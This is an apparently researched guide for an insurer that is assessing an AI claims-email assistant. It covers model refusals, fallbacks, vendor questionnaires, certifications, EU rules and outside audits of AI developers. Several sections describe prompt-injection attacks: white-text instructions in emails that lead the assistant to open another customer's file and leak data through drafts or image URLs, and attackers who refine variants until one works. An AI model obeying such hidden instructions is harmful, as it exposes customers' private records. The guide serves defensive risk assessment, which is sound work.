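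The refusals had little effect on average scores. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure. On graduate-level science questions, however, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93% to 56%. An insurer that covers laboratories could therefore find that the model often refuses to work on the claims it most needs help with, even though a car insurer might hardly notice the classifiers.

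Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had measured. An application vendor can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one older agent system, a provider's content filter had stopped the controlling model, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The insurer's vendor should record which model wrote each draft and tell the handler when a model has refused.

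Anthropic initially went further with requests for help developing advanced AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the report published with the models, as saying that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for instance by altering the request or adjusting its internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. After angry reactions, it reversed the policy within 48 hours, apologized and said that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead, with the switch visible to users.

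Anthropic had a practical reason for the secrecy. Users who can see when a safeguard acts can experiment until they get around it, so a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests and flags more innocent ones. Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning but still considers the original policy a serious mistake, because far more customers would worry about hidden limits than would ever meet them. A vendor whose results suddenly got worse could no longer rule out the provider as the cause. That objection seems stronger than the case for secrecy, at least for paying business customers, who can plan around a refusal but not around a deliberately worse answer.

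The policy would hardly have affected the insurer, which doesn't develop AI models. But Anthropic had disclosed the limits in a 319-page document that few buyers would read. Pinning the model version wouldn't have protected anyone either, because a provider can adjust its safeguards without changing the model's name.

### What a fallback costs

Waiting is the simplest fallback for a short outage. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed run agents that don't need to respond immediately, and some process requests overnight. The insurer can let claims emails queue for a few hours and have handlers pick out the urgent ones. A company whose agent answers the phone can't wait, so it needs a second model ready at all times.

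If an outage lasted weeks, the insurer would need another model or enough people to do the work. An older model from the same laboratory is the easiest substitute, because the vendor already has a contract and the instructions may need few changes. That would have been enough in June 2026, but it would not help if the laboratory's whole service failed or if the vendor and the laboratory had a contract dispute.

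A second laboratory covers those cases but takes more work. The vendor has to adapt its instructions, run every regression test twice and keep both versions current as each laboratory retires models on its own schedule. The insurer has to approve another company that will receive its customers' data and has its own retention rules. Software that can send requests to several laboratories makes switching easier, but Kim found it already in place in only about 3% of changes, and those projects were no more punctual than the rest. About 16% of the changes that named a new model added a second provider and kept the first.

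The substitute may also be less dependable than its average success rate suggests. In Li and colleagues' auto insurance tasks, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Kimi-K3 would lower the success rate from 66% to 51%. Across all their business tasks, the same switch would cut the share of tasks that the agent gets right every time by almost two-thirds. An insurer that lets its usual model send routine replies unsupervised should therefore have people read every draft while the substitute is running, which is also when staff are busiest.

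Unlike the stronger model, Kimi-K3 has had its parameters released, so a company that holds a copy can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. But the model is so large that a midsized insurer would probably have to rent machines to run it, and would then depend again on a supplier that could fail. A smaller open model would fit on the insurer's own hardware but would make more mistakes.

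Two suppliers can also depend on the same company. A second application vendor does not protect against a failure at the first vendor's laboratory if it uses the same one, and two laboratories may rent servers from the same cloud company. The insurer should ask both vendors which companies they depend on, and test the fallback by sending a day's claims through it.

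## How a buyer assesses an AI system before and after purchase

The order of the checks matters because an insurer that tests an assistant before deciding what data it may read will have to test it again afterward. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sets out a full sequence. The council, a coalition of US health companies that advises the government on security, wrote the guide for healthcare organizations, but little in the sequence is specific to healthcare. One of the guide's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells software for assessing vendors and may benefit from a long process.

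Adapted to the insurer, the steps look like this:

| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and inventory | The claims manager's description of the problem; a list of AI already in use | Head of IT | A use case, or a decision to manage without AI |
| Rating | The data the system sees and the actions it can take | Head of security | A risk level |
| Questionnaire | Questions chosen for that level, with the vendor's answers | Head of security | A list of gaps |
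| Review of evidence | Test reports, certificates, a list of the vendor's suppliers | Head of security | Advice to approve, approve with conditions or reject |
| Trial | Old claims and hostile test emails | Claims manager | Results, compared with limits set beforehand |
| Approval | Everything so far | Governance committee | Written approval with conditions |
| Monitoring | Logs, handlers' corrections, vendor notices | Claims manager | Regular reports and alarms |
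| Reassessment | A change, an incident or the yearly date | Governance committee | Approval renewed, narrowed or withdrawn |

The table differs from the guide in one way. The council puts contract negotiation before testing, so a buyer who follows that order learns how the product behaves only after signing. The insurer would do better to sign a short trial agreement first.

The buyer should also name one person responsible for each decision. TechInformed reports that in a survey for the security company Check Point, 44% of respondents said the security chief or team was primarily accountable for AI security, 40% said a committee and 36% said IT leadership. Those shares add up to 120%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer.

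### Request, inventory and rating

The claims manager's request should describe a problem, such as customers waiting four days for a first reply. The council wants buyers to consider solutions without AI at this point. An automatic acknowledgment with a claim number needs no language model and might satisfy many of those customers.

To find AI already in use, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests watching the network for traffic to known AI services, searching lists of installed software and reviewing exceptions that managers have granted. These methods can catch an insurer's claims handler using an outside chatbot on an office computer, but they miss AI that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier's traffic to the AI lab it uses never crosses the insurer's network. If the insurer's accounting supplier adds an AI feature in an update, the insurer will learn of it from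 the release notes or by asking. The council's sample policy therefore keeps AI features in purchased software switched off until a committee has reviewed them.

The guide has four impact levels. Email autocomplete is low impact. A system that supports decisions while people review all its output, such as the insurer's assistant, is medium. Fraud detection that denies claims automatically is high, and an AI-controlled ventilator is critical.

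Data sensitivity needs its own rating. The assistant only writes drafts, but it reads about injuries and bank details, so a rating based solely on its power to act would be too low. A system that reads only public storm warnings but can pay claims would rate low on data sensitivity and high on power to act. The insurer can use the higher of the two ratings to decide how closely to examine a system.

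### Two standard questionnaires

Standard questionnaires save work for both buyers and vendors. If 300 customers each wrote their own list of questions, a vendor would spend much of its time answering them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a free download that a vendor fills in about itself, with space to justify each answer and give evidence. According to the Alliance, it has 320 questions. They follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes as 247 control objectives in 18 domains. One domain, with 13 controls, concerns the model itself, including prompt injection and theft of the model's parameters. Many of the others, such as those on audit policy or staff devices, would also apply to ordinary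 software such as an accounting package.

The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire covers a supplier as a whole. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* gives the price as $7,000 a year for a corporate license and lists 21 domains, including human resources, physical security and AI. Another domain, "Nth party management", covers the supplier's own suppliers and the companies behind them. Shared Assessments also maps the questions to laws and standards, so a bank can use one set of answers for several purposes. In March 2026, it replaced the Excel workbook with a web service but kept the content (Shared Assessments, 2026).

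A large insurer might send the SIG to check the software company and the AI-CAIQ to check the assistant. The AI-CAIQ, which is free, and a page of the insurer's own questions would probably be enough for a midsized insurer buying one product.

### Answers that give evidence

Standard questions are often so broad that a buyer learns little from a "Yes". The first question in the older general form, *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2*, is whether audit policies are "established, documented, approved, communicated, applied, evaluated, and maintained". In one copy the answer is "Yes", and the column for an explanation is marked optional. A vendor that wrote a policy and forgot about it would be tempted to give the same answer. Neglected policies are probably common, since 45% of the respondents in Check Point's survey had documented AI security policies but only 14% actively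 enforced and audited them.

Wolfia, which helps vendors answer questionnaires, lists reviewers' follow-up questions and the documents they expect, such as a completed risk assessment for a feature already in use. The table shows one question each from the AI-CAIQ, the health council's guide and Wolfia, with invented answers. In the second question, "PHI" means patients' health information.

| Question | An answer that only asserts | An answer that gives evidence |
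|---|---|---|
| "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" | Yes. | Yes, last on March 3. The minutes are attached, with the two changes we made. |
| "Is any PHI used to train the AI model?" | No. We take privacy very seriously. | No. The attached clause in our contract with the laboratory forbids it. The laboratory keeps requests for 30 days. |
| "How do you assess prompt injection and data exfiltration risk specifically?" | We use industry-leading safeguards. | In September we sent 500 hostile emails to the version you would use. Ten worked. The report lists them and what we changed. |

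The vendor admits ten failures in the last answer, but it is still the best answer in the table because the insurer can check it. If a buyer marks vendors down for reporting failures, they will soon give answers like the ones in the middle column.

Buyers sometimes ask vendors for assertions rather than evidence. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample policy, for example, requires vendors to attest that their AI's output does not lead to biased results, which no vendor of a language model can know. A request for test results by customer group would be harder to meet just by signing a statement.

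The head of security then has to read what the vendor attached. Each report should give its date, the version tested and what the testers left out. A certificate may cover the vendor's offices but not the assistant. Johnson (2026), in *Planning, Due Diligence, and Contracting for Third Party AI*, also tells buyers to require evidence of adversarial testing and a list of the product's components. Johnson advises Shared Assessments, which sells the SIG questionnaire, but these requests go beyond what a completed questionnaire would show. If nobody at the buying company can judge this evidence, Johnson suggests hiring an outside expert or delaying the purchase.

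Evidence about the vendor does not cover how the buyer set up the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* therefore tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on the provider's audits.

### A trial on old claims

The vendor's test results may not hold for the insurer, because the insurer's customers write differently and its database has its own gaps. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends first running the product in a separate test environment and comparing its performance on local data with what the vendor reported.

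The insurer could run the trial on 300 closed claims for which handlers know the right reply, including some with missing documents. The test mailbox should be unable to send email to real customers. The claims contain personal data, so before the first email goes in, the trial agreement has to specify what the vendor and the laboratory may keep. The insurer can also add invented customers to the test database. If one of their addresses appears in a draft to somebody else, the insurer will know it came from that database.

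The claims manager should set the pass mark before seeing any results, or the temptation to explain away failures will be strong.

Even if the assistant makes no serious mistakes in a trial of 300 independent drafts, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20,000 emails a month, that would be 200 serious mistakes a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 drafts without a serious mistake, which few buyers have time to check by hand. A trial of ordinary size can therefore rule out a bad product, but it isn't enough to justify letting the assistant send drafts without review.

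Buyers can run hostile tests in the same environment. The council's list includes prompt injection, checks that an agent has only the permissions it needs, and a rehearsal of switching back to the old way of working. In Check Point's survey, 56% of companies had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested only on an ad hoc basis.

### What one hostile email could cost

The hostile tests supply one of the three numbers that the insurer needs for a rough estimate of its risk. All the figures here are invented:

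- 20,000 emails a month come from outside.
- One in 10,000 is hostile, which makes two a month.
- Hidden instructions succeed 2% of the time.

The expected number of successful attacks is 20,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 0.04 a month. That is 0.48 a year, or about one every two years. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

The 2% success rate could come from a test in which 10 of 500 hostile emails worked, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The figure of one hostile email in 10,000 is a much weaker guess. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly mentioned résumés in which about one in a hundred applicants had hidden instructions. If customers did the same in claims as often, the insurer would receive 200 such emails a month, and four would succeed.

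Adaptive attackers distort the estimate more than either uncertainty does. The 2% success rate applies to a fixed set of emails, each sent once. An attacker who sends 50 different versions, each with an independent 2% chance, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. One who practices on a private account might find a version that succeeds 80% of the time. If the insurer still receives two hostile emails a month, it should then expect 1.6 successes a month instead of 0.04. The attacker can also send 500 copies in one night. Measuring the 2% more precisely wouldn't help, because attackers can change the success rate.

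The insurer has more control over how much a successful attack costs. If an attack can send out 2,000 customers' records through image URLs, and each record costs the insurer $200 in notices, legal work and compensation, the total is $400,000. If the insurer instead limits outgoing data to plain-text replies to the address on file, a hidden instruction could still produce a false promise of payment that a handler misses, at a cost of perhaps $5,000.

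| | Expected successes a year | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as delivered | 0.48 | $400,000 | $192,000 |
| Better model, 0.5% success rate | 0.12 | $400,000 | $48,000 |
| Same model, exit closed | 0.48 | $5,000 | $2,400 |

The better model cuts the expected loss by three-quarters if real attacks resemble those in the test set, but each successful attack still causes a $400,000 loss. Closing the exit reduces that loss to $5,000 per attack, even if every attack succeeds.

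Attackers sometimes get data out despite controls meant to block it, as happened with Microsoft's list of approved addresses. If one attack in twenty did so here, the expected loss would be about $11,900 a year. That is still a quarter of the expected loss with the better model, but the largest possible loss would return to $400,000. The insurer should therefore also limit the record search, so that an attack can reach only one customer's file instead of 2,000.

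### Approval with conditions

The governance committee can use the trial results and the estimate to approve the assistant for a narrow use. It might limit the assistant to motor claims and ten handlers for three months. The assistant would draft replies in plain text with access only to the sender's record, and a handler would approve every reply. The Health Sector Coordinating Council similarly suggests starting with pilot users or one department and monitoring more closely during that time. Each condition needs a named person and a date so that someone notices if it lapses.

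The committee should also write down the risk it has accepted, which in this case is that an occasional draft will contain a false promise and a handler may miss it. If that happens in the second month, the committee can compare the event with what it expected, and the claims manager doesn't have to defend an unrecorded decision.

### Monitoring after launch

The rate at which handlers correct drafts is the easiest warning sign to monitor. If they normally rewrite 6% of 1,000 drafts a day, a jump to 9% is noticeable within a day, but a rise to 6.5% takes about two working weeks to distinguish from chance. A falling rate can mean better drafts or less careful handlers, and the buyer can use the planted faulty drafts to help tell which.

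Security settings also need regular checks because, the council warns, a vendor's update can reset them to their defaults. For example, an update could turn images back on in drafts and reopen a route for data to leave, and the estimate depends on that route staying closed. Someone at the insurer should send a test email with an image after every update, which takes five minutes.

### When to assess again

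The council recommends a full reassessment every year or at contract renewal, and a review whenever the technology or its intended use changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) lists new models, new regulations and security incidents as reasons for an unscheduled assessment.

The insurer does not have to repeat the whole assessment after a change. If the laboratory replaces the model, the insurer can repeat just the trial, because the vendor's staff policies have not changed. If the vendor adds a supplier that will handle customers' data, the insurer has to ask about storage and training again but may not need new test drafts.

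Giving the system more access requires the most reassessment. If the claims manager wants the assistant to send routine replies without a handler checking them, the assistant no longer fits the medium level, because people don't review all its output. This is true even though the model is the same and the change takes one click. The trial result that was good enough for drafts is now too weak, and the estimate has to assume that nobody will catch a false promise. Such requests tend to come after a few good months, when the committee is least inclined to repeat the assessment.

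At renewal, the insurer also has to consider leaving its vendor. Johnson suggests asking during planning whether the effort of switching would keep the company with a vendor it no longer wants. By renewal, the answer may be yes, especially if the handlers who used to write the letters have left.

### Banks, insurers and public bodies

Financial companies in the EU have less choice about how they assess suppliers because they fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). According to Copla's *DORA Contractual Arrangements Explained*, the act covers banks and insurers and has applied in full since January 17, 2025. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces Article 28, under which a company that buys technology services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its legal duties. An EU insurer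 therefore remains answerable to its regulator even if the vendor's questionnaire showed no problems.

The same article requires companies to manage this risk in proportion to its scale and complexity, so one drafting assistant doesn't need as much scrutiny as a core banking system. But Advisera's *Article 30* shows that the contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract a service that supports a "critical or important function". The insurer has to decide whether claims correspondence is such a function. If it is, the law requires the insurer to assess the laboratory behind the assistant too. Bastion's *DORA Contractual Requirements* adds that companies need rights of access, inspection and audit, which few midsized buyers would get from a vendor just by asking.

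US banks have looser rules for this kind of product. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers models that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks understand the design of any model they buy from a vendor, have the model validated and keep comparing its output with real outcomes, even when the vendor won't share the code.

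A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to decide through their own risk management what controls such tools need. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from one of the other two regulators, said a request for information on banks' use of such AI would come "in the near future". As of July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. A US bank therefore has detailed advice on a traditional credit model and much less on an agent that writes to its customers. It could reasonably apply the guidance's section on vendor models to such an agent, since none of the three recommendations there depends on the kind of model.

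Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator encourages the companies it oversees, including insurers, to consider AI when they assess vendors' controls.

Government buyers can rely on a shared assessment. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies, is phasing in new requirements for detecting and responding to vulnerabilities between July 2026 and March 2027. It is also introducing requirements for continuous monitoring and sharing certification data. An agency can then follow a supplier's security between yearly reviews, which the insurer could do only if its vendor agreed. These requirements cover the security of the cloud service, so an agency would still need its own trial to find out whether an assistant gives correct answers.

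### Old answers and missing suppliers

Vendors write the questionnaire answers themselves, now with the help of software. Aguardic, for example, drafts answers to questions about AI controls from an uploaded file. It tells customers that its answers describe "controls that become live once your workspace is set up". A vendor could therefore send an insurer a well-written description of a control that isn't running yet. The insurer can guard against this by asking for evidence that only a running control produces, such as last month's log of blocked requests.

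A vendor's answers to a security questionnaire can also become outdated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) is a public entry for an AI product from OneShield, which makes insurance software. OneShield completed the self-assessment on November 3, 2025, using version 1.0.2 of the AI-CAIQ, which was the version the registry accepted at the time, according to the Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025). The same answers were still on display five months later, by which time a product's model and permissions could have changed. The Alliance released version 1.1 of the questionnaire in June 2026.

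The SIG has a feature that prevents changes to completed answers, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon*. This feature stops a vendor from quietly rewriting its answers after an incident, but it can't keep them up to date.

A buyer seldom learns much by asking about the vendor's own suppliers. Both the SIG and the health council's guide include such questions, but the software company can only pass on what the laboratory tells it, which may be no more than the laboratory's public documents. The professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed called this blind faith. The insurer should at least get the name of every company that will receive its customers' data, so that it can look up that company's incidents and retirement notices itself.

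There is little evidence that these assessments prevent breaches. The product pages for the AI-CAIQ and SIG questionnaires give no figures on whether vendors with better answers have fewer incidents. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most existing ways of evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. They propose that outside assessors interview the people who build, run and use a system, and examine its data and test results. They tried this process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing tool at a public agency, and also interviewed six experts. The process found problems specific to each system, but the researchers call this early evidence and don't claim that a good process causes good results.

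Interviews by outside assessors would suit a midsized insurer well, if the vendor gave the assessors access. Such an insurer has less leverage than JPMorgan, which can threaten to leave a supplier, and may get only a link to a web page when it sends a vendor 320 questions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a short list of basic questions for small organizations and encourages them to share what they learn. Several insurers that use the same vendor could also request a joint trial.

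## What certificates and outside audits prove

A demonstration shows the insurer whether an assistant writes good letters, but not whether it would obey an instruction hidden in white text. Suppose the insurer compares two products whose drafts read equally well. One vendor spent a year restricting what its assistant can reach. The other did not, and charges less. Both promise strong security on their websites, so with no other evidence the insurer will probably buy the cheaper product.

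### Good and bad products at one price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

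The same could happen with claims assistants. In this invented example, half of the vendors sell each kind:

| | Secure assistant | Easily hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the insurer, per year | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost to the vendor, per year | $80,000 | $30,000 |

An insurer that can't tell a secure product from a weak one should pay at most $70,000. The secure vendor loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or stops spending on security. Only weak products are left, and once insurers realize this, they pay no more than $40,000. Yet the insurer and the secure vendor would both have gained from a deal at $90,000.

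Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the idea to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Customers can't recognize secure software and won't pay extra for it, so vendors have little reason to build it. The real market is probably less gloomy than the example, because buyers can run trials and talk to other customers. But a trial of ordinary claims reveals little about attacks, and other customers may not know about attacks on them.

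A certificate can fix such a market if it costs a weak vendor much more than a secure one. Suppose insurers pay $100,000 for a certified assistant. The weak vendor earns $10,000 without a certificate and $70,000 minus the certificate's cost with one, so it will buy any certificate that costs it less than $60,000. The secure vendor can afford only $20,000. The certificate therefore has to cost the weak vendor at least $60,000 and the secure vendor no more than $20,000. A demanding test of the product can meet both conditions, because the weak vendor would have to rebuild its assistant to pass. If it did, the insurer would still get a secure product.

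A certificate that costs both vendors $15,000 in fees and paperwork doesn't distinguish the secure vendor from the less secure one. Both buy it, insurers go back to offering $70,000, and the secure vendor now needs $95,000 to break even.

Certificates that are easy to get can attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried TRUSTe's privacy seal with other websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. A dubious site presumably gains more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. Edelman did not find this effect for a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, so the strictness of the standard seems to matter a great deal.

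### Five forms of assurance

A software vendor that wants to reassure business customers usually starts with SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. SOC 2 is an auditor's report based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is a similar standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI program builds on the AI-CAIQ questionnaire. AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents.

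| | Subject | Examiner | Period | Who sets the scope | Does anyone test the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Design of the vendor's controls | Accounting firm | One date | Vendor | Not normally |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Design of the controls, and whether they worked | Accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 past months | Vendor | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | System for managing information security | Certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Vendor | No |
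| ISO/IEC 42001 | System for managing AI, including impact assessments | Certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Vendor | No, but the vendor must have a process for testing |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor's own questionnaire answers | Vendor | Yearly update | Vendor | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Questionnaire answers plus ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body for the ISO part | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | Vendor | No |
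| AIUC-1 | Controls for an agent, and the agent itself | Outside auditor and testers | One year, with tests every quarter | The standard, for the product the vendor submits | Yes |

A certificate's scope is easy to overlook. A vendor can obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its hosting department but not the team that builds the assistant. The insurer should ask for the certificate, which states the scope in a sentence or two, and the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the vendor uses and explains why it left out the rest.

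A buyer should check which company a certificate was issued to. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An application vendor that builds on Claude may mention this on its own security page, but the certificate covers Anthropic's management of AI, not the vendor's.

A certified product can have serious flaws even when the certificate covers it. Microsoft announced in 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The ReLeak flaws of 2026, through which an attacker could use an unread email to steal company data, were in that product. The certification body didn't necessarily make a mistake, because its task was to examine how Microsoft assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and handles problems. Microsoft repaired the flaws within weeks or months of hearing about them, and a company with no such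 process might have taken longer.

AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the insurer's question because testers attack the agent. But they test it as the vendor set it up, and the insurer may connect a larger database or switch on another tool. The results also depend on how the testers choose their attacks, as with the attack tests that model providers publish. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to want customers for both products but also a reason not to certify agents that will cause expensive claims. The standard dates from 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether certified agents fail less often than others.

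### Passing SOC 2 with a weak assistant

Suppose the software company that sells the claims assistant wants a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor describes its system and chooses the categories. Security is compulsory. Availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correctness of processing are optional.
2. The vendor lists its controls. Staff log in with a second factor, managers review everyone's access each quarter, and a second programmer checks each change to the software.
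3. The auditor picks samples from the period, such as 25 changes to the software, and looks for proof that somebody checked each one.
4. The auditor writes an opinion and lists the exceptions, meaning the cases in which a control failed.

An attacker can get customer data into an AI assistant's draft even when every control on the audit's list works. For example, a stranger sends an email with instructions hidden in white text. The assistant follows them, using its own valid account to open another customer's file and copy the address into a draft. The stranger never logs in to the vendor's systems or breaks any encryption.

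A SOC 2 report can cover prompt injection. The criteria require the vendor to identify risks, and a careful vendor would list this one. However, the vendor also writes the control. If the control is a system prompt instruction telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, the auditor can confirm that it was in the prompt all year, but nobody has to test whether it works by sending a hostile email.

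Sampling can also miss failures. If programmers skipped the check on one change in twenty, a random sample of 25 changes would contain no skipped check about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵), and the auditor would report no exception. That is probably good enough for a routine like this, but the auditor's opinion doesn't prove that no control ever failed.

The vendor's report may also leave out the laboratory. Auditors call a supplier like this a subservice organization, and the vendor can "carve out" the laboratory's controls, so the auditor doesn't examine them. The insurer then needs a SOC 2 report from the laboratory that covers the servers that process its claims emails. The vendor's report also lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of handlers who leave. The auditor's conclusions assume that customers operate these controls.

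SOC 2 is still worth having, because the vendor stores copies of claims emails and data leakage is the risk buyers name most often. A clean Type 2 report covering twelve months is decent evidence that former employees lose their access and that somebody looks at the security alarms. But so many established vendors have one that it hardly distinguishes them. The lack of a report is more informative, since the vendor may be very new or may have tried and found that it couldn't pass.

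Vendors choose and pay the auditors who assess them for SOC 2 and the ISO standards. Anderson criticized this arrangement in 2001 for government security evaluations, where vendors could look for the most lenient laboratory. Some of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed distrusted certificates for similar reasons. A buyer can't change who pays, but it can look up the audit firm. If the firm is unknown, or the vendor's report is almost identical to another company's, the buyer should ask to speak to the auditor.

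### What Article 15 will require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the product itself. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The supplier must declare the accuracy levels, and how it measured them, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. It must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its output or performance.

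The article lists several such attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an email with hidden instructions seems to fit the second category. The article uses the word "appropriate" without setting a pass mark, so suppliers, and eventually regulators and courts, have to decide whether an assistant that follows the instructions in one hostile email in fifty is secure enough.

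Harmonized standards are supposed to make the EU AI Act's requirements more concrete. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give suppliers this presumption, because it concerns how a company manages AI, while the act concerns the safety of each product.

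The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in large part because the standards were late. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states agreed to move that date to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

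Even then, the insurer's assistant will probably fall outside the article, because the list of high-risk uses covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, not AI used for letters about car damage. For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own product, so a health insurer that buys a pricing system in 2028 may receive a declaration of conformity that no outsider has checked. The declaration will still be more useful than a marketing claim, because the supplier is legally responsible for it and must keep technical documentation that authorities can demand.

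### Audits that go deeper

For the laboratories behind these products, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that use confidential information and cover the whole company. They want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction. They define four levels of assurance:

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system. This was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026.
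- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the organization as a whole.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

The paper recommends the first level for developers of advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a very good audit today depends partly on the developer's honesty.

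The levels would be useful on a vendor's security page, since "independently audited" can mean anything from a week of testing a chatbot to months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. A finding about the claims assistant might hold only for a certain model, system prompt and set of tools, so the insurer would know it had expired when the laboratory replaced the model. A SOC 2 report doesn't expire this way, so buyers have to guess when it stops being useful.

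To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. People moving between laboratories and auditors would have to observe a waiting period. The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if laboratories accepted such audits. The proposals would also restrict auditors somewhat, which makes the proposals a little more credible.

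### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic opened its offices to outside evaluators in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

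Anthropic used its right to redact when METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR describes the right to redact more broadly than EconoTimes does, as covering any nonpublic information in the post.

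Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main points, and METR admits that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. But readers know exactly what is missing, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most SOC 2 reports disclose less about what the auditor did not see.

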